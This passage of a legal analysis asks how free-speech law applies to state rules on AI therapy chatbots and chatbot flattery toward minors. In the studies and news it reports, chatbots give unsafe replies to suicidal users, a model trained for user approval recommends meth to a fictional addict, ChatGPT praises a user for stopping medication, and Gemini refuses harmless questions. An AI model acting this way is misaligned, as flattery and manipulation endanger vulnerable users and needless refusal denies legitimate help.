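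Companies have also begun to cite *Chiles* outside health care. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes three such suits, none decided as of July. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is challenging a New York law that restricts such software. It argues that its recommendations are advice, as Chiles's were. Applying one of Gorsuch's tests, New York replies that the recommendations are bound up with price-fixing, which is illegal, whereas counseling is not. xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, but the state repealed the relevant provisions in May. The remaining suit concerns what California's public employers may say about unions. RealPage's case is the closest to chatbots, because it concerns whether a program's recommendations get the same protection as a counselor's advice.

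### From the counselor to the chatbot

The reasoning about labels carries over, so a state cannot turn a chatbot's replies into conduct by calling them "therapy", or give them less protection by calling them professional speech. Gorsuch's two tests also apply, and they leave the state some room. In a state where helping someone commit suicide is a crime, a rule against giving suicidal users instructions might restrict speech integrally related to unlawful conduct. That argument could not support a rule against consoling lonely users.

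The state's best argument for distinguishing chatbots from Chiles is that they have no license. Chiles had already met Colorado's requirements, and the state still wanted to control what she said. A chatbot has met none, so a law that reserves therapy for licensed people looks more like the traditional rules on qualifications. But New Jersey's law survived because the doctors could easily get a license, and no chatbot can earn a master's degree or complete supervised practice. The requirement effectively bans software from providing therapy, which is one of the difficulties with Illinois's law on AI therapy.

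Hartz's question about people without licenses would also come up. The District of Columbia's licensing law exempts people who do not hold themselves out as practicing a health occupation, such as clergy and family caregivers. If a state lets a life coach or an aunt console someone after a divorce, it has to explain why a chatbot may not. The state could answer that one chatbot talks to millions of people at any hour and that nobody supervises its replies, but under strict scrutiny it would need evidence that this causes harm.

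Malpractice law is also hard to apply to chatbots. Gorsuch could point to it as an existing remedy because counselors owe their clients a professional duty of care. A chatbot's operator has no professional license and may owe no such duty, so an injured user has to try negligence or product liability, as Garcia did. A state could argue that this gap justifies stricter rules for chatbots than for counselors. An operator could reply that negligence and product liability suits also require proof of injury, which Gorsuch valued in malpractice law.

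The largest difference between Chiles's case and one about a chatbot is that no human is speaking. Gorsuch wrote of every individual's right to decide what to say, and Chiles had opinions that Colorado would not let her express to clients. A chatbot has no such right, so the ruling helps an operator only if a court first accepts that the output is the company's speech or that users have a right to receive it.

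Users' choice to talk to a chatbot helps an operator that relies on their right to receive speech. Gorsuch stressed that Chiles spoke with consenting clients who had told her their goals. An adult who opens a companion app to talk about a divorce has also chosen the conversation and can end it at any moment. The choice is less clear when a user asks for help with an essay and ends up discussing suicide, or when a 13-year-old talks to a chatbot without a parent's knowledge. Jackson's concern about patients who cannot judge the advice they get also applies to these users, who lack the assurance that a license gives Chiles's clients.

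## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's law on AI therapy restricts a whole kind of conversation regardless of viewpoint, unlike Colorado's law, which let counselors take one side of a question and forbade the other. Many of the companies the Illinois law restricts are unlicensed. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on August 1, 2025, after both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly passed it unanimously, and it took effect immediately.

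The Act lists emotional support, reassurance and empathy among the activities it forbids, but only in its rule for licensed therapists. The rule for everyone else uses different, vaguer words. Readers who miss this difference can easily mistake the Act for a ban on chatbots that comfort people.

### Two bans with different targets

Section 20(a) bars anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but it also covers unlicensed humans. The Act defines therapy as services meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health.

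Section 20(b) restricts how licensed therapists themselves use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing, client records and similar support, but need the client's written consent if the AI works on a recorded session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, produce treatment plans without their approval, or interact directly with clients in any form of "therapeutic communication". The Act defines that term as interaction "conducted in a clinical or professional setting" that aims to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioral concern. Its five examples include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

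The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act does not define a violation, so the department would have to decide whether to count products, users or individual replies. Clients cannot sue under the Act, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a wellness app.

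The Act's definition of a licensed professional ends with a catch-all for anyone else the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Read literally, section 20(a) therefore bars psychiatrists, who are physicians, from offering psychotherapy, and section 20(b) leaves them free to use AI as they like. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended either result, but a challenger would cite the clause as evidence that they did not draft the Act carefully.

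### A grieving user

Suppose a widow in Peoria tells ChatGPT that she has barely slept since her husband died and blames herself for not calling a doctor sooner. The chatbot replies that such guilt is common in grief, asks what he was like, and suggests that she write him a letter. The reply reflects her feelings, offers a strategy and reassures her, all of which the Act lists as examples of therapeutic communication. Section 20(b) still does not apply, because OpenAI is not a licensed professional and the widow is not using ChatGPT through one.

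The result changes if the widow's own counselor gives her a chatbot to use between sessions and it sends the same reply. The counselor has then violated the Act by letting AI interact with a client in therapeutic communication, even if the counselor reads every exchange that evening.

Section 20(a) could apply to OpenAI only if ChatGPT is a therapy service. The definition depends on a service's purpose, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for homework, code and recipes as well as consolation. The Act also exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy, which suggests that legislators cared most about how a product is presented. Representative Bob Morgan, a sponsor, said in IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that residents would keep their relaxation and calming apps.

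There is a reasonable argument that the Act also covers general-purpose chatbots. A reply meant to make a widow feel better is, in ordinary English, meant to improve her mental health, and a company can provide a service without advertising it. When the governor signed the Act, IDFPR's head, Mario Treto, objected to programs that "pull information from all corners of the internet", which describes ChatGPT better than it describes a specialized therapy app. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, Rinehart (2025) asked how regulators should treat general-purpose systems that naturally respond to users' worries with empathy, and found little guidance in the Act's text.

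On the better reading, neither ban applies to ChatGPT in this conversation. But a companion app that offers a character called "Grief Counselor", asks the widow about her mood each morning and promises to help her heal is, on almost any reading, providing a service to improve her mental health. Many apps fall somewhere between these two cases. A nervous operator might protect itself by telling its chatbot to answer every Illinois user's grief with a hotline number, which would do little to help the widow.

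### Nevada, Maine and Colorado

Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's and handles the widow's case more clearly. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids operators to offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. OpenAI did not program ChatGPT specifically to treat grief. Nevada also forbids operators to claim that a chatbot is a therapist or can provide professional care, or knowingly to program it to make that claim. The word "knowingly" protects an operator whose chatbot claims a psychology degree without being programmed to do so.

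Maine followed Illinois's model. The Maine Legislature's *LD 2082* (2026), which the governor signed on April 13, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional provides it. According to Orrick, the law exempts AI that researchers use solely within an approved project or that federal health agencies have authorized, and it treats violations as unfair trade practices. Illinois has no research exception, but a bill in its General Assembly would create one for academic medical centers, on the ground that such research could expand access to treatment.

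Vermont's version, the General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), reserves mental health services for mental health professionals, but its list of professionals includes unlicensed psychotherapists. Vermont therefore allows some unlicensed people to provide therapy but forbids software to do so.

Colorado's law is weaker than two reports suggest. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) both describe it as a ban. The bill introduced in February (Colorado General Assembly, *HB26-1195*) did contain an Illinois-style ban on offering psychotherapy to the public, but the version the governor signed in June (Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 26-1195*) does not. Between those dates, the Supreme Court ruled against Colorado in *Chiles*, which may partly explain why the ban was dropped.

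For the public, the act's remaining rule restricts claims about AI systems. Nobody may use words in a system's advertising, interface or output that imply that a licensed therapist is behind it or that it is equivalent to one. It is also illegal to claim that the system provides psychotherapy or that its conversations are as confidential as a therapist's. The act exempts journaling, coaching and other wellness tools that do not treat disorders and that state clearly that they are no substitute for clinical care.

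Colorado also lets licensed therapists do more with AI than Illinois does. They may let it talk with a client in a live session if they take part too. In Denver, the Peoria counselor could use her chatbot with the widow in the room, but she could not send the widow home with it as a treatment.

### Tennessee's narrower model

Tennessee's law is less than a page long, according to LexBlog (2026). A company that develops or deploys an AI system may not advertise it or represent it to the public as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one. Injured people can sue. An app may still comfort the widow every night for a year, and even use the methods of cognitive behavioral therapy, as long as its maker does not present it that way. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a similar law the same week.

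Some of the claims these laws forbid could turn out to be true. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychologist is false, but Colorado's ban on implying that a chatbot is "equivalent to" a therapist could one day prohibit a true statement, if a company's well-run trial showed that its users recovered as well as patients in ordinary therapy. The First Amendment gives truthful advertising considerable protection, so Colorado would then have to defend that part of its rule with evidence. Trial results would matter less under Tennessee's law, which depends more on credentials.

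| State | Ban on offering AI therapy to the public | General chatbot that comforts a griever | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Probably lawful | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Yes, for systems "specifically programmed" to give care | Lawful | $15,000 |
| Maine | Yes, with an exception for research | Probably lawful | Set by unfair-trade law |
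| Colorado | No | Lawful if it makes no forbidden claim | $20,000 |
| Tennessee | No | Lawful if its maker makes no forbidden claim | $5,000 |

The Colorado figure comes from a Colorado General Assembly fiscal note (2026) and applies to deceptive trade practices. Licensed therapists who break the state's rules on AI face fines of up to $5,000.

### Content, viewpoint and qualifications

If a court treats a chatbot's output as speech, then after *Chiles*, Illinois cannot escape review by calling the conversation treatment. The state might argue instead that the output is integral to unlawful conduct, namely unlicensed therapy. That argument is circular, because the talk is unlawful only under the Act itself, and a state could defend any ban on speech the same way.

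Illinois would next argue that section 20(a) is content-neutral, citing *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). In that case the Supreme Court held that a billboard rule was not content-based merely because an official had to read a sign to apply it. Illinois would say that its rule likewise depends on a service's purpose, regardless of what anyone says during it.

That argument works better against some companies than others. Ash Therapy sells what it calls "the first AI designed for therapy", so an official can classify the product from its advertising. ChatGPT is a single app that the same user can ask about both recipes and bereavement. If Illinois applied section 20(a) to the widow's conversation but not to her request for a recipe, the two would differ only in the subject and purpose of the words, and a court would very probably call that distinction content-based. Section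 20(b) is even more vulnerable to that challenge, because it defines therapeutic communication partly by what the words do, such as reassuring a person in distress.

The Act is probably viewpoint-neutral, because neither ban favors an opinion about grief, sexuality or medication. A challenger could argue that the Act lets a chatbot be cold to a widow but not kind to her, and that the Court has treated rules against giving offense as viewpoint discrimination. That argument is weak, because the Act would also forbid a stern AI therapist, and it regulates a service rather than an attitude. Illinois's law is therefore close to the kind Justice Kagan described when she left open how strictly courts should review content-based but viewpoint-neutral rules.

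The state also describes the Act as a regulation of qualifications. Section 20(a) fits that description on its face, since it requires everyone to have a license, but the Act's exceptions fit it less well. The Act exempts peer support, which people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction can provide without any training. Illinois would therefore face Judge Hartz's question about why unlicensed people may do what the state forbids to others. It can answer that these people have knowledge gained from their own suffering. Vermont would find the question harder to answer because it lets unlicensed psychotherapists practice.

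Section 20(b) restricts what the counselor in Peoria may use with clients even though she is licensed, so it is not a rule about qualifications. Illinois would compare it to forbidding a dentist to let a receptionist drill teeth, a rule about delegating care to the untrained. The counselor would compare it to forbidding her to hand a client a workbook on grief. The chatbot resembles the workbook because it consists of words, and it resembles the receptionist because it responds to the patient in ways the professional did not choose. Courts have not said which resemblance matters legally.

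### Unlicensed advice after *Chiles*

Federal courts have considered licensing requirements for people whose work consists only of talking in several cases, none of which binds the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois. The most useful to Illinois is *Brokamp v. James* (2023). The Second Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to New York's license for counselors and ruled against Elizabeth Brokamp, who later won in Washington.

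*Chiles* undermined decisions that treated counseling as conduct, but *Brokamp v. James* did not rest on that idea. *Brokamp* remains the law in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though its authority elsewhere has been weaker since the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Brokamp in June 2026. The National Association of Social Workers, whose Illinois chapter helped develop the Act, has said that *Chiles* raises concerns about how courts will treat state rules on professional practice. According to the trade blog Psychotherapy Notes, the two 2026 rulings could make it much harder for states to regulate psychotherapy at all.

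*Serafine v. Branaman* (2016) is the most helpful precedent for a challenger to Illinois's law. Mary Louise Serafine, who had no psychologist's license, described herself as a psychologist on her website when she ran for the Texas Senate in 2010. The state board told her to stop. The Fifth Circuit held that she could use the word in her campaign. It also struck down part of Texas's definition of psychological practice because it was broad enough to cover the personal advice that friends and grandparents give about everyday problems. Illinois's phrase "improve an individual's mental health" is similarly broad.

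*Chiles* strengthens *Serafine*, which had treated advice as speech ten years earlier. *Moody* limits the use of *Serafine* against Illinois by making facial challenges harder to win, and so do Illinois's exceptions for peer support and self-help, which remove some of the applications that troubled the Fifth Circuit. *Serafine* also supports Tennessee's model only in part. A state may stop a company from calling its product a psychologist in an advertisement, but a ban on a title can also reach protected speech, as it did in Serafine's campaign.

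The speakers in *Upsolve v. James* come closest to software. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trains volunteers who are not lawyers to follow a written guide as they help poor New Yorkers fill out a simple form when debt collectors sue them. New York's rules against practicing law without a license forbid this. In 2022 a trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the state from enforcing the rules against Upsolve and a South Bronx pastor who worked with it, as reported in Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*. The Second Circuit reversed in September 2025. It agreed that the rules regulate speech but held that they face only intermediate scrutiny because they depend on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026).

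The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal on March 30, 2026, the day before it decided *Chiles*. Courts can infer little about the merits from the refusal. Upsolve's lawyers had conceded in their *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that the petition seemed moot, because the trial court had dismissed the whole complaint on March 5. The case is now back at the Second Circuit, where the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* describes the important question as whether New York must present evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. A supporting brief from the Cato Institute (2026) cites *Chiles* and argues that the state has alternatives to a ban.

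That question would probably decide an Illinois case too. Even intermediate scrutiny requires a state to show a real harm that its rule will reduce, and there is more evidence both for and against AI therapy than for and against free help with a court form.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best evidence for someone challenging the ban is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, all much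 larger improvements than in the waiting group. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

A judge should discount the result somewhat because people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better by comparison. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies. The trial therefore supports supervised therapy from one specialized AI system much more than it supports an unsupervised app.

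Spytska (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in war-torn parts of Ukraine either to a chatbot called Friend or to regular sessions with a therapist. Anxiety fell by about 45% to 50% with the therapist and 30% to 35% with the chatbot. Illinois could cite this gap to defend its ban, and a challenger could reply that the chatbot gave substantial help to women who might otherwise have had none. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that a ban could prematurely keep people from a safe and effective treatment.

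Neither trial can determine how chatbots affect the risk of suicide, the harm that legislators fear most. If a chatbot doubled the rate of suicide attempts over some period from one user in a thousand to two, a trial would need more than 40,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Regulators will have to judge that risk from weaker evidence for a long time.

### Unsafe replies

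Most of that evidence comes from tests of what chatbots say to people in crisis. *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) tested models and commercial therapy bots with messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious conditions. In one, a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots simply answered the question. Human therapists responded appropriately to the same kind of messages 93% of the time, while the models failed about a fifth of the time or more.

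*Performance of Mental Health Chatbot Agents in Detecting and Managing Suicidal Ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbot apps with increasingly explicit suicidal messages. No app gave a fully adequate response by the researchers' criteria, and nearly half gave inadequate ones.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used general chatbots. Thirteen clinicians rated the danger of 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that the clinicians rated most dangerous. For questions one tier down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time and Claude 69%. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless questions about suicide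 statistics.

These studies help Illinois but show less than it needs, because they measure chatbots' replies rather than what happened to anyone afterward. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court rejected California's studies of violent video games because they showed correlation, not that the games caused harm. The tests also go out of date quickly, and developers have already replaced the models that the researchers used. The finding about general chatbots matters little to section 20(a) if, as seems likely, that section does not cover them.

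IDFPR's announcement of the Act cited a weak example, a report that an AI therapist had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional recovering addict. The line comes from an experiment in which Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues deliberately trained a model to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The experiment shows that training for approval can teach a model to tell vulnerable people what they want to hear, but it is not evidence about any therapy product on sale in Illinois.

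Survey evidence is also ambiguous. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group, cites a national study of young people who had asked generative AI for mental health advice, in which more than 40% never got a referral to professional help or a crisis line. Some of them needed a referral, but others may not have, for example if they had asked how to calm down before an exam.

### Suits and enforcement so far

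As of early December 2026, no challenge to the Illinois Act or fine under it had become public. But soon after Pritzker signed the Act, Ash Therapy blocked users in Illinois and told them that the state was still working out its policy, Rinehart reports.

In the closest enforcement action, Pennsylvania relied on its older laws to sue Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license, over characters that posed as psychiatrists. Ruttenberg (2026) reports the suit in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* and urges every state to do the same. If the characters claimed to be licensed, Pennsylvania can win by proving that claim false, without asking a court to decide whether software may give therapy.

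A company in Ash's position could sue Illinois before paying any fine, as Chiles did in Colorado, if it showed that only the threat of a penalty keeps it out of the state. It would first have to establish that its chatbot's output is protected speech. A licensed therapist would start from a stronger position because she is a human speaker whose clients have agreed to the treatment, and Illinois cannot object to her qualifications. If she proposed to use a chatbot like Therabot between sessions and review its conversations, the best clinical trial evidence would also support her case.

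Against either plaintiff, Illinois should defend the narrowest reading of its law. It would argue that section 20(a) covers only products that companies hold out as therapy, so the widow could still talk to ChatGPT and anyone could still use a meditation app. Citing *Brokamp v. James*, it would describe the Act as an ordinary licensing rule that favors no opinion and ask for intermediate scrutiny. As evidence of the need for the law, it would point to the tests in which chatbots gave unsafe replies and argue that a patient in crisis cannot easily tell a good reply from a dangerous one. Its position would be stronger if IDFPR had already adopted the narrow reading in a regulation, because a federal court cannot rewrite a state law to save it.

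The challenger's best argument is that other states have adopted narrower rules. Utah permits mental health chatbots but makes them disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data. Tennessee punishes false claims of professional credentials, and Colorado allows a therapist to use AI in a live session. Under strict scrutiny, Illinois would have to explain why none of these rules would protect its residents nearly as well as a ban, and it has no evidence comparing them. The announcement of the Act would further weaken the state's case, because it listed "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers among the law's benefits. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether shielding a trade from competition is even a legitimate aim, and no court is likely to find it compelling, as strict scrutiny requires.

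If strict scrutiny applies, Illinois would probably lose to the therapist and might well lose to Ash. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has a fair chance of winning against an unsupervised app, where the crisis tests matter most, and a poorer chance against a therapist who reads the transcripts.

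## Bans on validation and emotional manipulation: California's vetoed bill and later laws

Unlike Illinois's act on AI therapy, several newer laws depend on whether a chatbot agrees with the user, at least when the user is a child. California's legislature passed an early version in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislators built on the bill's wording when they banned chatbot flattery the next year.

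### AB 1064 and the veto

Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. According to the text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), they were:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
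- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting "validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires" above factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five

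The fifth item would have made some kinds of agreement with users illegal. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and an injured child could have sued for punitive damages.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill. According to the legislature's final analysis, California Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the coalition argued that whether a reply puts a user's beliefs above accuracy is "highly subjective" and that on many topics nobody can determine what is accurate. It also argued that a chatbot should sometimes defer to what a child believes, such as when a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT about Santa.

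Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the behaviors it listed "abhorrent", but he thought its broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. He opposed this because he believed teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. He had just signed SB 243, and he promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

Newsom did not mention free speech, but his objection would also have mattered in court. No operator can guarantee that its chatbot is incapable of flattering a child, so the only safe way to comply would have been to exclude children, including from harmless uses such as help with algebra. Courts strike down speech laws for that kind of overreach even under intermediate scrutiny.

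### The 2026 bills

In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups criticized the measure and how the two sponsors drafted it, and the sponsors halted the effort, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

Legislators then built on the measure in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Both contained a clause on sycophancy, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) described in April. A third bill, SB 300, dealt with sexual content for minors rather than validation (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300 (Padilla)*). Legislators moved AB 2023 (LegiScan 2026) and SB 300 (CalMatters 2026) to the inactive file on August 30, a day before the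 deadline for passing bills, and neither became law. SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed its final Senate vote 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it.

The clause on sycophancy changed a great deal during drafting. Under the June draft, operators would have had to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. A reply was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice." The drafters borrowed that last test from California privacy law, which uses it to define *dark patterns*, interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

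Neither definition is in the final law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". They must also take reasonable measures to keep it from expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to be conscious, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These duties start on July 1, 2027.

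The law is milder than AB 1064. Operators must make reasonable efforts but need not guarantee a result, and the flattery clause does not mention the child's beliefs or their accuracy. The maximum penalty per affected child is $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious distress. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), even the business coalition that opposed the bill welcomed the fact that it lets minors keep using chatbots.

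Other parts of the act may be easier to attack than the flattery clause. The act limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, limits that only a parent can change. In February a federal court in Virginia blocked a one-hour limit on social media with the same structure. The act also repeals SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, including its limit on sexually explicit content. The repeal apparently takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the duties that replace them.

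### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

*Washington House Bill 2225* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), which Governor Bob Ferguson had requested, became law on March 24, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which the law ties to starting or prolonging an emotional relationship between the chatbot and a minor.

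The House-passed version, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists eight such techniques. A chatbot may not prompt a minor to come back for companionship, imitate a romantic partner, or encourage the minor to keep secrets from parents. It may not feign loneliness or guilt when the user tries to end a conversation or delete an account. The list also includes "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The firm Fisher Phillips's (2026) summary of the enacted law still includes excessive praise.

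The Washington rules apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Adults there therefore do not have to prove their age to get an unrestricted chatbot, whereas adults in New York do. The drawback is that the operator of a general chatbot has a reason not to learn its users' ages.

The clauses on validation and praise differ in what an official would have to decide before enforcing them:

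| Clause | What it targets | What an official must judge |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Putting a child's beliefs or desires above accuracy or safety | Whether the belief is true, or acting on it dangerous |
| SB 1119, June draft | Validation that serves engagement and impairs the child's choices | The reply's purpose or effect, and the child's state of mind |
| SB 1119, as enacted | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context | How much praise was deserved |
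| Washington | Excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use | How much praise is too much, and why the chatbot gives it |
| New York | Features that generate flattery or sycophancy | Whether a reply is flattering or sycophantic |

### Does a ban on validation take sides?

Supporters say these rules treat every opinion alike. A chatbot that flatters a socialist about a school essay breaks New York's rule just as one that flatters a libertarian does. Colorado's law in *Chiles* specified which answer a counselor could give to a particular question, while a ban on flattery does not. On this view, the law regulates a sales technique, much as a state might forbid a salesman to pose as a customer's friend.

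The Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), an Asian American rock band called the Slants challenged a federal rule against registering trademarks that disparage people or groups. The government said the rule was neutral because it protected every group equally. All eight justices who took part ruled for the band. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, wrote that forbidding all sides to criticize their opponents made a law more viewpoint-based. A challenger could argue that if a state may not penalize insults while allowing praise, it also may not forbid a chatbot to tell a girl that her poem is dazzling while allowing it to tell her that the poem is dull.

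The comparison is imperfect because California's and Washington's laws prohibit only excessive praise, so a chatbot may still praise a good poem. But deciding whether praise is excessive requires an opinion about how good the poem is.

AB 1064 had a more serious problem. Its validation clause would have required officials to decide which of a child's beliefs were accurate, yet a chatbot that talked a child out of a true belief would not have violated it. A legislature concerned only with accuracy would have forbidden that too. Supporters can answer that chatbots err mostly by agreeing too much, so the legislature addressed the problem it saw. That explains the choice, but the clause would still have penalized agreement but not disagreement.

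The June draft of SB 1119 came closer to neutrality because it regulated replies based on their purpose and effect on the user, whether or not the user was right. The enacted clause is probably content-based, since applying it requires reading the praise, but whether it is also viewpoint-based depends on the subject of the conversation.

### Three conversations

A 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot that the governor has done more for renters than anyone in the state's history. The chatbot agrees warmly and adds that the user understands politics better than most adults.

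The first half of that reply would have violated AB 1064 if the chatbot put the user's belief above accuracy. The attorney general, an elected politician who may be the governor's ally or rival, would have had to decide whether the governor's record justified the claim. Courts would very probably call that viewpoint discrimination. New York's law covers flattery "with the user", so it applies more naturally to the compliment on the user's understanding of politics. SB 1119 does not specify whom the chatbot must not overpraise. Read literally, it could also cover praise of the governor, but a court would have good reason to limit it to praise of the child.

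A 17-year-old might tell a chatbot that she is going to stop taking her antidepressant tonight, and it might reply that it is proud of her. A similar exchange occurred after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025. A user wrote about having stopped medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And, I honor your journey." OpenAI withdrew part of the update after four days.

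The state's interest is much stronger here, because stopping some antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. Even so, a rule that lets a chatbot encourage patients to continue treatment but forbids it to support stopping is one-sided, as Colorado's law was in *Chiles*. The rule could also lead a chatbot to second-guess a girl whose doctor had told her to stop.

Another clause of SB 1119 fits this case better. It requires operators to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from sharing health concerns with a professional or a trusted adult. A court could apply it without deciding whether the girl should take the pills. The clause still favors one message, since the chatbot may encourage her to talk to a doctor but may not discourage her. Even so, few speech rules would be easier to defend under strict scrutiny, because the clause bars only a narrow statement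 and the possible harm is serious.

A 40-year-old man tells a chatbot that his marriage is over, and it replies that he is right and deserves better. Although he is an adult, he may get the version of the chatbot that state rules require for children. In New York, that happens if he declines an age check. In California, an operator can avoid determining users' ages by applying the children's protections to everyone.

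The reply contains little that anyone could check for accuracy. An official who called it "sycophantic" would in effect be saying that the man should have heard the case for staying. A chatbot that urged him to save the marriage, however insistently, would not be called sycophantic unless that was what he wanted to hear. The official would also know only his side of the story, and if his wife has been hitting him, agreement may be the best reply he could get. Religious beliefs and delusions make the problem harder, because a state that penalizes validating false beliefs has to decide which beliefs are false.

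### The same clause for adults and for minors

If a state applied AB 1064's validation clause to adults and a court treated chatbot output as protected speech, the clause would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. The state would have to show a compelling interest in keeping chatbots from agreeing with adults, and in *Virginia Pharmacy* the Court rejected a state's attempt to keep information from adults for their own good. The state would also have an alternative that restricts no one, a setting that lets users ask for blunter replies.

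The clause would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, because it would cover so many harmless conversations. A state also cannot easily defend a rule for children that limits adults. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court struck down a law against selling books unsuitable for the young because it reduced adults to reading only what was fit for children. This objection applies directly to New York. California is in a better position because its operators will usually rely on an age signal that a parent or user sets on the device, which requires little of adults.

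The state's interest is stronger for minors, and courts readily accept that protecting children's well-being is compelling. But *Brown*, the case about violent video games, makes the rest of the test hard to meet. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The Court required California to prove that violent games directly cause harm. It also asked why the state had singled out games when cartoons had similar effects, and it noted that the industry's ratings already helped parents choose.

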